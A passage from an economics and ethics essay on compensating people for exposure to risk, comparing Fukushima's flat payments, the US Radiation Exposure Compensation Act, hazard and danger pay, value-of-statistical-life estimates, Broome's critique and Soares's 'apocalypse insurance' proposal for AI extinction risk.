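Southern Fukushima and Marumori, a town in neighboring Miyagi Prefecture, fell outside the committee's boundary. TEPCO chose to pay children and pregnant women in southern Fukushima anyway, and in *Additional Compensation for the Voluntary Evacuees* (2013) it announced further payments there and in Marumori. After the 2022 revision, the standard sum for other adults in these places was ¥100,000, half of what people inside the boundary got.

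In 2022 the committee considered widening the boundary and decided not to. According to the science ministry's *Questions and Answers on the Fifth Supplement* (2023), its expert advisers still found the original boundary reasonable and urged caution because TEPCO was already paying people outside it. Those payments are a weak reason for caution, since they leave the people outside the boundary dependent on TEPCO's goodwill.

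Many voluntary evacuees wanted TEPCO to cover their actual costs. TEPCO answered that this would require laborious applications and delay payment, according to The Japan Times' *Tepco to pay 600000 to pregnant voluntary evacuees* (2012). Instead it added ¥200,000 for each child or pregnant woman who had left. TEPCO's first claim form for evacuees had been 60 pages long, with a 160-page brochure, and had asked for receipts that many of them could not supply, according to NucNet's *NEA report details lessons learned from Fukushima compensation*.

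A group of legal scholars led by Ryoichi Yoshimura objected to calling these departures voluntary. In its draft *Proposals for Revising the Interim Guidelines* (2022), the group argued that the accident had forced people out, and that those who stayed were still living with restrictions and anxiety about radiation.

The committee had said that its figures were not caps, and some people won far more in court. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TEPCO ordered to pay couple who 'voluntarily' fled Fukushima after nuclear disaster* describes a Kyoto judgment that awarded a couple ¥30.46 million because the husband had developed mental illness after they left. Under the 2011 guidelines, two adults would have received ¥160,000 (¥80,000 each), less than a hundredth of that. Because the court was compensating for an illness, the award doesn't show that ¥80,000 was too little for exposure alone.

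Others asked why people who received different doses got the same amount. Under the 2022 payment for health anxiety, someone who left a contaminated village in the first week gets as much as someone who stayed for months. The ministry replied that residents couldn't learn their local dose at the time, so it was reasonable to treat their anxiety as equal. It also wanted to spare them having to prove when they left. These are good reasons to pay everyone equally for anxiety, but not for exposure, because people who stayed longer absorbed more radiation.

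### The American payments

The United States tested nuclear weapons in the open air on its own territory between 1945 and 1962. In 1990, Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA) to give people who later became ill an alternative to suing. The act covers "downwinders", who happened to live where the fallout came down and are the group most like Fukushima's residents. It also covers uranium workers, test participants and, since 2025, people who lived near certain sites contaminated with waste from the first atomic bombs.

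The Justice Department's page *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* gives two conditions for downwinders. First, they must have spent a year in an affected area between January 21, 1951 and November 6, 1962, or been there for the whole period from June 30 to July 31, 1962. The affected areas are Utah, Idaho, New Mexico and parts of Arizona and Nevada, and for New Mexico the year can start as early as September 1944. Second, they must have later developed a listed disease, such as leukemia, multiple myeloma, or cancer of the thyroid, breast, lung or colon. The list excludes some cancers, including chronic lymphocytic leukemia and Hodgkin's lymphoma.

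A downwinder who meets both conditions gets $100,000, or the survivors share it if the person has died. Claimants don't have to prove that fallout caused the disease, so a lifelong smoker with lung cancer can qualify. People who had the same exposure but stayed healthy get nothing.

RECA lapsed in June 2024 after the House of Representatives failed to renew it. Congress revived it on July 4, 2025, doubled the downwinders' payment to $100,000, and included residents of New Mexico, 80 years after the first atomic bomb exploded there in July 1945. The Justice Department (2026) reported on November 17 that people had filed over 67,000 claims since the renewal and that it had approved over 14,000, worth more than $1 billion. A month earlier, nearly 50,000 claims were still waiting for a decision, according to WBAP's *Nearly 50,000 Nuclear Exposure Claims Pending As DOJ Approves $859M* (2026).

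These totals include all four groups, but the Justice Department's *AWARDS TO DATE 05/27/2026* (2026) counts downwinders separately. By late May 2026, downwinders had filed 14,469 claims under the renewed law, and the department had approved 2,115 and denied none. Before the renewal, it had approved 27,312 downwinders' claims and denied 5,312.

People can file new claims only until December 31, 2027. Cold War Patriots, a group for former nuclear workers, says the deadline was meant to contain costs and win support from both parties. The deadline is a serious flaw in a scheme that compensates people for cancer. Someone who was a baby in Utah in 1962 will be about 65 when claims close, and could easily get a listed cancer at 70.

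Congress may change the law again. *A Major New RECA Expansion Bill Is Here* (Obee, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Guam's delegate introduced a bill to expand RECA. Guam is not currently among the law's affected areas.

### One resident under both schemes

Imagine Sato, a 30-year-old teacher who was living in Fukushima City on the day of the accident. She was not pregnant, and she stayed.

| | Fukushima's flat payments | RECA for downwinders |
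|---|---|---|
| What triggers payment | Living in a listed municipality on March 11, 2011 | A listed disease after time in an affected area |
| What people must prove | Address, and age or pregnancy for the larger sum | Presence in the area and diagnosis |
| Sum | ¥200,000, or ¥400,000 for children and pregnant women | $100,000 |
| Who pays | TEPCO, with help from a state-backed fund | Federal taxpayers |
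| When | From about a year after the accident | Decades after the tests |
| Who is left out | People outside the boundary, unless TEPCO chooses to pay or they win individual claims | Healthy people, people with other diseases, and anyone who falls ill too late to claim |

If Sato stays healthy, she gets ¥200,000 in total under Japan's scheme, about $1,500 at the late-2022 exchange rate, but would get nothing under rules like RECA's.

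Suppose instead that she develops leukemia in 2031. She keeps her ¥200,000 and can also claim for the illness, since the committee's guidelines treat radiation sickness as a separate loss. According to the translation in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Japan's Compensation System for Nuclear Damage* (2012), TEPCO owes her for the illness only if radiation from the accident caused it, which may be impossible to show for a single case of leukemia. Under an American-style scheme, she would need only her diagnosis and proof that she had lived in the city long enough. She would get $100,000, more than 60 times her flat payment.

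If Sato had moved to Osaka a week after the accident, she would still get Japan's full flat payment, because it depends on where she lived on a single day. An American-style rule that required a year's residence after the accident would exclude her.

RECA's promise may be worth more on average than Sato's $1,500. Perhaps a quarter of Americans develop one of the listed cancers at some point, with or without fallout. For someone who could be sure of collecting if diagnosed, a one-in-four chance of $100,000 is worth $25,000. But most of that value comes from cancers that the tests didn't cause, so it doesn't measure the risk that the government imposed. Jonathan Guynn, the official who runs the program, describes the recipients as people "subject to increased risk of disease", although healthy people who faced the same risk get nothing.

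### When everyone is exposed

If an AI catastrophe could kill anyone on Earth, payments for that risk would not need to depend on where people lived, and no town like Marumori would be left just outside the boundary. But the scheme would still need a rule about when someone had to be alive to qualify. TEPCO based eligibility on where people lived on March 11, 2011. A single payment to everyone alive on a chosen date would exclude a child born the next day, who might live through most of the danger. Paying everyone alive each year would suit a risk that lasts for years, because people would receive more the longer they were exposed.

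Equal payments would also be easier to defend, because everyone alive in a given year faces the same risk of extinction. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity might be more dangerous in some countries than in others, but nobody knows which ones. In that case, the Japanese ministry's argument that residents couldn't know their doses would be a fair reason to pay everyone the same.

Japan's method of setting the sum is less useful. The committee consulted earlier court awards for distress without bodily injury and allowed something for living costs, but it didn't calculate anyone's chance of dying. If AI developers paid ¥200,000, or about $1,500, to each of eight billion people, the bill would be $12 trillion whether the risk was 0.1% or 10%. The committee could also cite explosions and radiation readings to show that fear was reasonable, whereas a panel on AI would have to rely mostly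 on disputed forecasts.

RECA's rule on causation could help the survivors of a smaller AI catastrophe. If an AI-designed virus blinded millions of people, and several developers' systems might have helped create it, survivors could collect compensation by showing that they had the injury and had been somewhere the virus spread. They would not have to trace the virus to one company's model. The rule would not help people who were exposed but unharmed.

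Funding compensation for AI risk from the federal budget, as the United States does for radiation exposure, would be a mistake. The budget put about $2.18 billion into RECA's fund for fiscal 2026, according to OpenOMB's *Payment to Radiation Exposure Compensation Trust Fund*. Federal funding makes some sense when the whole country pays the small minority who qualify. But if everyone is exposed and receives the same payment, taxpayers as a group get their own money back. The money to compensate the public as a whole has to come from AI developers.

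Matsuura (2024), a former official in the ministry's compensation office, explains that under Japanese law a nuclear operator must pay for an accident even if it wasn't at fault, and that its liability has no upper limit. But unlimited liability is useful only while the operator or a backer can pay, and the operator has to arrange just ¥120 billion of cover in advance. By late October 2012, compensation for the Fukushima accident had already reached about ¥1,334 billion, 11 times as much. The state-backed fund helped TEPCO pay the amount above its cover.

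Both radiation schemes started paying after the release, when TEPCO and the US Treasury still existed and most of the exposed people were alive. TEPCO's flat payments came faster than RECA's, but still a year after the reactors exploded. A payment like Sato's would have to arrive before the accident to work for an AI extinction.

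## Hazard pay: how wages price a risk of death

Some workers are already paid for facing a danger before anyone knows whether it will hurt them. A roofer may earn more than an equally skilled floor layer because he might fall, and he keeps the extra pay even if he never falls. Nozick mentioned such wages as an everyday example of compensating everyone exposed to a risk. Governments rely heavily on these wages to price a risk of death.

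Adam Smith explained in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that when workers can choose between two jobs, the employer offering the less pleasant one has to pay more or go without workers. He reported that a coal miner in Newcastle commonly earned about twice as much as an ordinary laborer. Economists now call the extra pay a *compensating wage difference*.

Adam Smith thought that a danger didn't raise wages if people hoped to survive it through courage and skill. Young men, for example, went to sea partly for the narrow escapes. He wrote that pay was high where courage was no help, as in trades known to ruin workers' health, and courage wouldn't help anyone in an AI extinction either.

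### The value of a statistical life

Economists measure the extra pay by collecting data on thousands of workers and matching each worker to the death rate in their occupation or industry. They then compare people with similar education and experience who face different risks. If the riskier jobs pay more, the difference is their estimate of the price of the risk.

Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra $1,000 a year for a job that adds a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying that year. On average, the added risk kills one of them a year, and together they receive $10 million in extra pay. That $10 million equals each worker's extra pay divided by the added risk ($1,000 ÷ 1/10,000), and economists call it the *value of a statistical life*.

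The name is misleading because each worker agreed to a small risk of death for $1,000, not to certain death for $10 million. The $10 million is only a convenient way to state that price, as a shop might price saffron by the kilogram even though customers buy only a few grams.

The U.S. Department of Transportation currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, last updated March 2026). The figure was $9.1 million for 2012 and has risen with prices and incomes. At $14.2 million, removing a 1 in 100,000 risk of death is worth $142. If a guardrail removed that much risk for each of 10,000 drivers, the department would count the benefit as $1.42 million.

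Theusch drives a truck, one of the more dangerous common jobs in the United States. About 27 in 100,000 American truck drivers die at work each year. At the official price for a risk of death, his pay should include roughly $3,800 a year for that risk. His risk at work is close to the lowest risk from AI under the LEAP panel's rapid scenario, 22 in 100,000 a year, but he isn't paid anything for the AI risk.

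In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a money value on the lives saved by new rules on fine particles and ozone (Bloomberg, *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health*, 2026). The agency called its past valuations too uncertain. The Salata Institute's *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution* argues that even a wide range is more useful than no estimate. That seems right, and it also applies to AI, where leaving out an uncertain risk amounts to counting it as zero.

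### What wage studies can get wrong

Workers can only ask for extra pay for dangers they know about. Buckley didn't worry about asbestos until he took a class on it, so we can't infer from his earlier wages what he would have charged for the risk. Workers who overestimate a danger would instead raise the price.

Hazard pay also depends on bargaining power. If a mine is the only employer in town, it can pay little for danger. A worker who is behind on rent may accept a risk that a richer person would refuse. *Philosophical Origins of the Economic Valuation of Life* describes market prices as reflecting people's ignorance and irrationality as well as the distribution of income. If developers used wages to set payments, they would owe someone in a poor country far less than an American for the same danger.

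The most serious problem for the AI case is self-selection. In 1976 the economists Richard Thaler and Sherwin Rosen studied men in unusually dangerous jobs and estimated the value of a statistical life at about $200,000 in 1967 dollars, or roughly $2 million today. Men who take such jobs are often the ones who mind danger least, so their wages are weak evidence of the pay other people would want for the same risk.

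For example, suppose a town has 20,000 adults. Half would accept a 1-in-10,000 risk of death for $1,000, and the other half would require $4,000. A factory that needs 10,000 workers can hire the first group, and an economist studying their wages will find a value of $10 million per statistical life. If the factory's smoke instead exposes the whole town to the same risk, paying everyone enough to accept it would cost $50 million for two expected deaths, or $25 million each. AI developers expose everybody, including people who would never take a dangerous job, so the price workers accept is probably too low for the public.

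Economists' choices about which estimates to report can also distort the figures. Viscusi, in *Best Estimate Selection Bias in the Value of a Statistical Life*, finds that the estimates researchers publish are biased, and that the bias is much greater among those they pick as their best. Correcting for this in the full set of estimates gives an average of $8.1 million. Wage studies therefore support a value in the millions of dollars, but they aren't precise enough to determine exactly how much compensation is owed.

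### Danger pay in the armed forces

A roofer's wage pays him a single sum for his skill, the heat and the risk of falling, whereas soldiers get a separate payment for danger.

The United States has two main kinds of danger pay for troops. *Imminent danger pay* goes to those serving in a foreign area that the Pentagon has designated as dangerous. *Hostile fire pay* goes to those who come under attack or serve where an attack puts them in grave danger. From October 2002, both paid $225 a month. Since October 1, 2026, hostile fire pay has been $450 a month and imminent danger pay $275, or $9.16 a day for part of a month, according to MyNavy Career Center's *Pay and Personnel Information Bulletin 26-26* (2026). The increase came in the seventh month of the conflict with Iran (Seck, *Troops get first increase in 24 years for hostile fire, danger pays*, 2026).

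A sailor who spends ten days on duty in Bahrain, a designated area, gets $91.60. If a missile lands close enough to put her in grave danger on one of those days, she gets $450 for the month instead, and she keeps the money even if she comes home unhurt. The Department of Defense's *Special Pay* (2022) lists exposure to an attack as a way to qualify for hostile fire pay, separate from being killed or wounded, so Summers would qualify under such a rule even if both hunters had missed him.

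Danger pay depends on when and where a soldier serves. The Pentagon designated Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates as danger areas from February 28, 2026, according to MyNavy HR (2026), and the designation ends in the third month after the operation against Iran is over. Soldiers who are only passing through a danger area, or visiting on leave from a post elsewhere, don't receive danger pay. A soldier hospitalized with a combat wound can keep receiving it for up to a year.

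The U.S. Code's *Pay and Allowances of the Uniformed Services* forbids different rates for officers and enlisted troops, and caps the two payments at the amounts now in force. A general therefore gets no more than a private for the same danger, which avoids one fault of ordinary wages.

The Pentagon says the new rates reflect the difference between being in a place where danger is possible and being attacked, according to *Pentagon Raises Hostile Fire and Imminent Danger Pay for First Time* (2026). But the payments are still a poor measure of what the danger is worth. At the Department of Transportation's price for a risk of death, $275 a month would cover a yearly risk of about 23 in 100,000. In the first years of the Iraq war, American troops there died at a rate of about 400 in 100,000 a year, a risk worth nearly $57,000 a year at the same price. Soldiers get other benefits, including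 tax relief in combat zones, but no bargaining ties danger pay to the size of the risk. When the navy raised danger pay, it also cut a separate hardship payment from $150 to $100 a month to keep the combined total within a limit, so a sailor who was receiving both that payment and imminent danger pay gained nothing.

Danger pay shows that a large institution can pay people for being exposed to a risk, whether or not they are injured or afraid, but it doesn't establish how much AI developers should pay.

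### What makes hazard pay fair

Most people find a roofer's extra wage acceptable if he knows roughly how dangerous the job is, can turn it down, and is paid before or while he takes the risk. If he doesn't know the danger, he can't judge the offer. If he can't refuse, the employer doesn't need to offer a fair wage. If he is paid only after he has fallen, the money may come too late to help him.

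It is less clear whether soldiers are free to refuse the risk. American soldiers volunteer for the army, but they can't turn down a particular war after enlisting. They have to accept or refuse the risk when they enlist, before anyone can predict the dangers they will face.

| | Knows the risk | Can refuse it | Receives money for it in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roofer | Roughly | Yes, by changing jobs | Yes |
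| Soldier in a danger area | Roughly | Only before enlisting | Yes |
| Employee of an AI developer | Better than most, though experts disagree | Can refuse the work but not the danger | Has a salary, but not for this risk |
| Theusch | Very little | No | No |

AI employees are more like the roofer than Theusch is. The 1,171 who signed the July 2026 warning about losing control of AI evidently knew about the danger, and they could resign. Many also receive high salaries and company shares. Some might treat this pay as hazard pay and use it as a guide to what the public should get.

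But a roofing company pays extra because the roofer would be safer laying floors. An engineer who quits an AI company faces the same chance of extinction wherever she works next, so the company doesn't have to pay her extra for that chance. Because every job comes with the same extinction risk, no job market can set a price for it. The engineer might want more money because she dislikes helping to build something dangerous, much as Smith's executioner earned good wages for work that people detested, but that would be pay for taking part rather than for the risk.

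*Valuing Life* points out that victims of pollution never sell a factory the right to pollute, and that future generations can't bargain with anyone alive today, which is part of the reason governments regulate such risks. For Theusch, the largest gap is that he can't refuse the risk. Even if a developer published its risk estimates and mailed him a check every month, he would still have no say in the price.

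### Why the price does not scale

Jones values a life at $10 million, multiplies this by a 1% risk of death, and concludes that an American would pay $100,000 to avoid the risk, which is more than the country's yearly output per person. The same multiplication gives $1 million for a 10% risk and $10 million for certain death. But people who value money only for what they can do with it would not accept any sum for certain death. They would not be alive to spend it, so the multiplication must fail at some point as the risk grows.

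A simple model shows where. Suppose a person will accept a one-time risk of death $p$ in return for a permanent rise in consumption from $c$ to $c'$ only if

$$(1-p)\,u(c') \ge u(c).$$

Here $u$ is utility, or how good the person's life is at each level of consumption, and death counts as zero. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses several versions of $u$, including $u(c)=7-1/c$, with present consumption set at 1. Life today is then worth 6. Doubling consumption raises this to 6.5, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7.

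Solving for the smallest acceptable rise gives $6p/(1-7p)$. For small risks this is close to $6p$, which is what simple multiplication would suggest, but the required rise quickly exceeds $6p$ by more as the risk grows.

| Risk of death | Rise suggested by multiplication | Rise the person actually needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 6% | 6.5% |
| 5% | 30% | 46% |
| 10% | 60% | 200% |
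| 14% | 84% | 4,200% |
| 15% | 90% | No sum is enough |

Someone who consumes $40,000 a year would need about $2,600 more every year for life to accept a 1% risk of death, and $80,000 more to accept a 10% risk. Above a risk of 1 in 7, or about 14.3%, no sum is enough. The person's life is now worth 6, and more money can raise that to at most 7. At a risk of 1 in 7, a six-sevenths chance of a life worth 7 has an expected value of 6, which the person already has without taking the risk.

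The 7 comes partly from wage studies. Jones divides a $10 million value of life by 40 remaining years, so each year is worth $250,000, or about six times what an average American consumed. Using the current value of $14.2 million and the higher consumption figure of $56,000 from Jones's later paper gives almost the same ceiling. But if self-selection means that ordinary people value their lives at twice the wage-study estimate, the ceiling falls to 1 in 13.

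This calculation is an illustration, not a finding about how much risk people can bear. Under another common assumption, logarithmic utility, extra money loses its value more slowly and there is no ceiling. Compensating for a 10% risk then takes a rise in consumption of only 95%, while a 50% risk takes about 400 times present consumption. The ceiling is lower if extra money loses its value faster than in the table, or if people would have grown richer anyway. With ordinary growth of 2% a year, the ceiling in Jones's model is about 7%. Longer lives would raise it, but they are a benefit of AI that money can't replace.

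The assumption of a ceiling is still plausible, because most people can think of a risk they wouldn't take for any amount of money. A ceiling would matter a good deal for AI. On this model, a developer whose work imposed a 10% risk, the low end of Hinton's range, could compensate people with a very large payment, but no amount of money would be enough at the high end of 20%.

The price also depends on whether a person already faces the risk. The figures above measure *willingness to accept*, the least a person would take in exchange for bearing a risk. *Willingness to pay* is the most a person would give up to remove a risk they already face. In the same model, someone facing a 10% risk would give up 37.5% of their consumption to remove it, whereas someone free of the risk would want a 200% rise in consumption to take it on. For a 1% risk the two figures are close, at 5.7% and 6.5%. If Theusch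 has a right not to be exposed, developers should pay him the amount he would accept, because using the amount he would pay to be safe assumes that he already had to bear the risk.

### Broome's sealed box

The philosopher John Broome attacked this way of pricing deaths in *Trying to value a life* (1978). The paper begins with a test that economists use for public projects. They ask each person who would lose from a project how much money would fully compensate them. If the winners pay all the losers that much and still come out ahead, the project is good. But no amount of money would compensate someone the project will kill, so one certain death makes the cost infinite.

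The economist E. J. Mishan had suggested a way around this. Most projects slightly raise the risk of death for many people, and no one can name in advance who will die. Each person would accept a modest sum for the added risk, and the total of those sums is the cost, as with the workers who took $1,000 each.

Broome thinks this takes unfair advantage of people's ignorance. Suppose a computer has worked out who will die in a project and sealed the names in a box. While the box is closed, everybody faces a small risk and accepts a small payment, so the project goes ahead. If somebody opened it, the people on the list would refuse any sum. Broome finds it absurd that the cost of the same deaths should depend on whether someone has opened the box. It is worse if the government has read the names and keeps them secret so that it can pay less.

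Broome also compares a project that will kill one known person with a project that will kill a thousand unknown people. The second is preferable under Mishan's method, because no finite sum would compensate the known victim. In another of Broome's examples, people ignore any risk as small as 1 in 10 million and ask for no money to bear it. A country of 50 million could then kill five people chosen at random without owing any compensation.

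Broome concludes that the right time to value a project is when its effects are settled, and that a government can already know somebody will die without knowing who. He infers only that the compensation test can't be used to judge a project that kills someone, not that every such project is wrong. No number of roses would compensate a person for some large losses, but that shows only that roses are a bad measure of those losses, and money is a bad measure of death in the same way. In a 2022 lecture, *How to value a person's life*, Broome returned to the problem and tried to reconcile economists' prices for risk with health economists' measures of healthy years.

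The standard reply is that the value of a statistical life is the price of a small risk, not of a death, and people take small risks for ordinary benefits all the time. Someone who drives across town to save $20 on groceries isn't confused about their interests, even though a few such shoppers die on the way. If governments counted each of those deaths as an infinite cost, they would have to reject roads that almost everyone wants, including most of the people who will die on them. A defender of the method can also account for the five uncompensated deaths by requiring payment even for risks too small to notice. At $14.2 million per statistical life, a risk of 1 in 10 million costs $1.42, and 50 million people would receive $71 million in total.

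The table of risks above explains part of the puzzle about names. Two people who each face a 5% risk of death need pay rises of 46% each, or 92% in total. If a test shows that one of them faces a 10% risk and the other none, the total rises to 200%, although the expected number of deaths hasn't changed. Concentrated risk costs more to compensate because the required pay rise grows faster than the risk, and a named victim is the extreme case of concentrated risk.

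The reply works well when nobody can know who will die, as with a shopper's risk, which is a fair gamble as far as anyone can tell. It works badly for the sealed box, because the information exists and the payer gains by not reading it. It also doesn't answer Broome's simplest point, that the payment makes the gamble acceptable beforehand but doesn't compensate the person who dies.

### When nobody dies or everybody does

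Broome's argument depends on knowing that a project will kill somebody. The risk of extinction from AI is more like the bomb in the laborers' field, which injures either all of them or none. Either everyone on Earth would die or no one would, so we can't know in advance that AI will kill somebody.

A government therefore can't say, as Broome does about ordinary projects, that it already knows the cost is infinite. If it waited until the effects were settled, either nobody would have died or everybody would have, leaving no one to calculate the cost. But if we take Broome's infinite cost literally, multiplying it by a 5% risk still gives an infinite cost, and so does multiplying it by a one-in-a-billion risk, which makes the method useless for choosing between them.

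A shared risk is in one respect easier to defend than an ordinary one. If the developer pays in advance, everyone takes the same gamble for the same money, so no unlucky minority is tricked into selling their lives cheaply while their neighbors profit.

But the ignorance may still be removable, because whether a particular AI system would turn on people could depend on facts that exist before its release. A developer that skips a safety test it could have run has left Broome's box closed, and one that hides worrying results is like the government that has read the names. In both cases the public would accept less compensation than it would with the information, so a payment based on public opinion then would be too low. The developer would have to investigate and publish the results before public opinion could be used to set the payment.

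Wages may also set too low a price even for a risk that everyone understands. Jones notes that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction like the death of 10% of the population, since each person has the same chance of dying, but that many people feel, with good reason, that the two are different. A miner may take dangerous work because the money will support his children even if he dies. Broome leaves out bequests to keep his argument simple, but extinction would make them impossible. If Theusch accepted payment for that risk and extinction followed, his family would die with him and nobody would inherit the money.

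## Apocalypse insurance: paying everyone before the risk is run

In 2023 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argued that developers should have to pay every person whose life they risk, before they take the risk. He called this "apocalypse insurance". A developer that followed it would owe Theusch money for exposure alone.

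Soares was writing for libertarians, who often distrust bans, and began with the example of a factory that blows lead dust onto a neighbor's child. Many libertarians would let the factory run as long as its owner pays for the damage. If the damage is bad enough, he will switch to another metal to avoid the bill.

Some people could do more damage than they can pay for. Suppose a hundred people each have a 1% chance of causing damage worth ten times everything they own. None of them could pay alone, but if each puts a tenth of their wealth into a fund, the fund will cover the one accident they can expect. Soares regards taking the same gamble without insurance as an indirect form of theft, because the gambler keeps any winnings but leaves other people with any losses.

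Ordinary liability insurance can't solve the problem when the accident is extinction. An insurer would sell a developer that policy for almost nothing, because nobody would survive to make a claim, and so low a premium would give the developer no reason to be careful. Soares therefore wants the developer to pay each person in advance, enough that the person would rather have both the money and the risk than neither. One commenter correctly objected that a payment in advance isn't insurance, so "hazard pay for everyone" would be a better name.

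The comparison with theft is the weakest step. A thief takes something from you, but Theusch can't identify anything a developer has taken if its AI turns out to be safe. Another commenter cited the libertarian Murray Rothbard, who held that a threat must be "palpable, immediate, and direct" to count as aggression, because he thought vaguer threats could be used to excuse any kind of tyranny. But Soares's argument doesn't depend on this comparison. It requires only that whoever profits from a gamble should carry its expected cost, and McCarthy's theory implies the same debt without relying on theft.

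Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic's stock-market prospectus warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO*, the prospectus also warns that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe. An investor who reads these warnings can offer less for the shares, but Theusch faces the same risk without buying any shares and has nobody to bargain with.

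Soares proposed apocalypse insurance to show that someone can object to what AI developers are doing without giving up free-market principles. He did not offer it as a workable scheme, and doubts that the world could organize one. The proposal leaves open how to assess the risk, whether developers could pay out of AI's future gains, and whether they owe anything for the people who would never be born because of a catastrophe. Soares supports a worldwide shutdown of advanced AI development, enforced by states, until people understand what they are building.

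### The bill for a 1% risk

At Jones's price of $100,000 for a 1% risk of death, compensating 340 million Americans would cost $34 trillion. Jones uses a figure of $85,000 of output per person, which puts US output at about $29 trillion a year, so the compensation would equal about 14 months of output. Output has grown since, at an annual rate of 6.2% in current dollars in the third quarter of 2026 according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), which brings the total a little closer to one year's output.

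No developer could pay anything like this. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (The Straits Times, *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO*, 2026), and OpenAI took in $10 billion (The Information, *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*). At that rate, their combined revenue is $108 billion a year, and paying the American bill would take all of it for 315 years. The bill is also 38 times the roughly $895 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend, mostly on computing power. If Anthropic's owners gave away the entire company at $2 trillion, the top of the valuation range that The Straits Times reports, each American would get about $5,900.

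That leaves out everyone who isn't American. Paying $100,000 to each of eight billion people would cost $800 trillion, roughly seven times the world's yearly output. A charge this large would work as a ban, and Soares wouldn't object, since the premiums are meant to make reckless projects unaffordable.

### What Jones was asking

Jones asked how much people should spend on making AI safer, not what developers owe anybody. In the model, a typical person gives up some consumption for ten years to reduce a single risk of extinction at the end. The main case starts with a 1% risk. Spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's output would remove a quarter of it. According to Jones, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of output every year, which lowers the risk only to 0.67%.

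Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including starting risks from zero to 2%. The best share of output to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1%. In about a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or the spending did too little to reduce it.

These percentages look too high given the dollar value Jones puts on a life. Ten years at 15.8% comes to about $134,000 per person, while cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000. The model appears to count ten years of spending when calculating how much safer people become, but only one year when calculating what they give up. If it counted all ten years in both calculations, the best share in the main case would be zero. The best share would be positive if the starting risk were above about 2.5%, or if safety work were two or three times as effective. The bill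 is unaffected because the $100,000 figure doesn't depend on the model.

Even with the right percentages, spending on safety would differ from compensating people for their exposure. The right amount to spend on safety depends on how much the money can lower the risk, while the amount a developer owes depends on the risk that remains. If no research could lower the risk, paying for research would be pointless, but developers would still owe each American the full $100,000. If research lowered the risk to 0.67%, they would owe each American $67,000. The payer is different too, since in Jones's model people pay for their own protection out of their incomes and nobody compensates anyone.

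### Twenty cents for a particle collider

The same method gives a trivial sum when the risk is small enough. In 1999 physicists were about to start a new collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State. Some people worried it might produce a *strangelet*, a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself until it consumed the Earth.

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, used astronomical observations to assess the danger. Cosmic rays have been colliding in space for billions of years, much as gold nuclei would collide at Brookhaven. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, some would have ended up inside stars and destroyed them, and astronomers would see more exploding stars than they do. Dar and colleagues used the number of explosions that astronomers could have mistaken for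 ordinary ones to conclude that the collider, making about 20 billion collisions a year, would be safe to run for 500 million years.

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, corrects that conclusion. The calculation puts an upper limit of 1 in 50 million on the chance of disaster over the collider's planned ten years. If the risk were that high, a collider that ran for 500 million years would probably destroy the Earth. The limit is not an estimate of the true risk, which is zero if current physics is right. Another group of physicists, reasoning from the survival of the Moon, got limits between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 50 billion, depending on their assumptions.

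At $10 million per life, a 1-in-50-million risk costs 20 cents per person, or $68 million for all Americans. The other group's limits on the risk would give between a fiftieth of a cent and $100 per person. Since these are upper limits, the amounts are the most the physicists could have owed.

An earlier risk estimate was higher and had less support. During the Second World War, physicists building the first atomic bomb considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the whole atmosphere. Three of them wrote a report that found this very unlikely but ended by calling further work "highly desirable", as Häggström recounts. The Trinity test went ahead in July 1945. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said later that he would have stopped if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent can't find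 any such calculation in the report. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had probably made the figure up and that it was far too high.

The table prices each risk for today's Americans by simple multiplication, which understates the payment for a risk as large as 10%.

| Risk of killing everyone | Payment per American | Total for the United States | OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue needed |
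|---|---|---|---|
| Collider, upper limit of 1 in 50 million | $0.20 | $68 million | 5½ hours |
| Trinity, Compton's 3 in a million | $30 | $10 billion | 5 weeks |
| AI, Jones's 1% | $100,000 | $34 trillion | 315 years |
| AI, Hubinger's 10% | $1 million | $340 trillion | 3,150 years |

Nobody asked or paid the public before the Trinity test or the collider, although only Trinity was secret. The New Mexicans who can now claim under the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA) are paid for cancer, not for the chance that the test would end the world.

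A risk can have a low price and still be unacceptable. When Kent wrote, there were six billion people, so a 1-in-50-million risk meant up to 120 expected deaths. Kent argues that no government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and that a gamble with the same expected deaths is at least as bad. British rules on nuclear waste suggest a much stricter standard. They allow a yearly risk of at most one in a million for an accident that kills about five people. Applying that standard consistently to the whole population would allow at most one chance in a quadrillion a year of killing everyone. At Jones's price, a developer that met this standard would owe the entire world about $80 a year in total.

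### The $100 billion estimate

One commenter on Soares's proposal estimated the worldwide bill at about $100 billion a year. The commenter started with a 0.38% chance that AI causes an apocalypse before 2100, a figure from forecasters with strong records, and valued the world at $2,100 trillion, which is 20 times its yearly output of about $105 trillion at the time. Multiplying that value by 0.38% gives roughly $8 trillion, or $104 billion a year in 77 equal payments.

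The arithmetic is right, and the result is about $13 per person per year. The total roughly equals the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so even this low bill would take nearly all of it.

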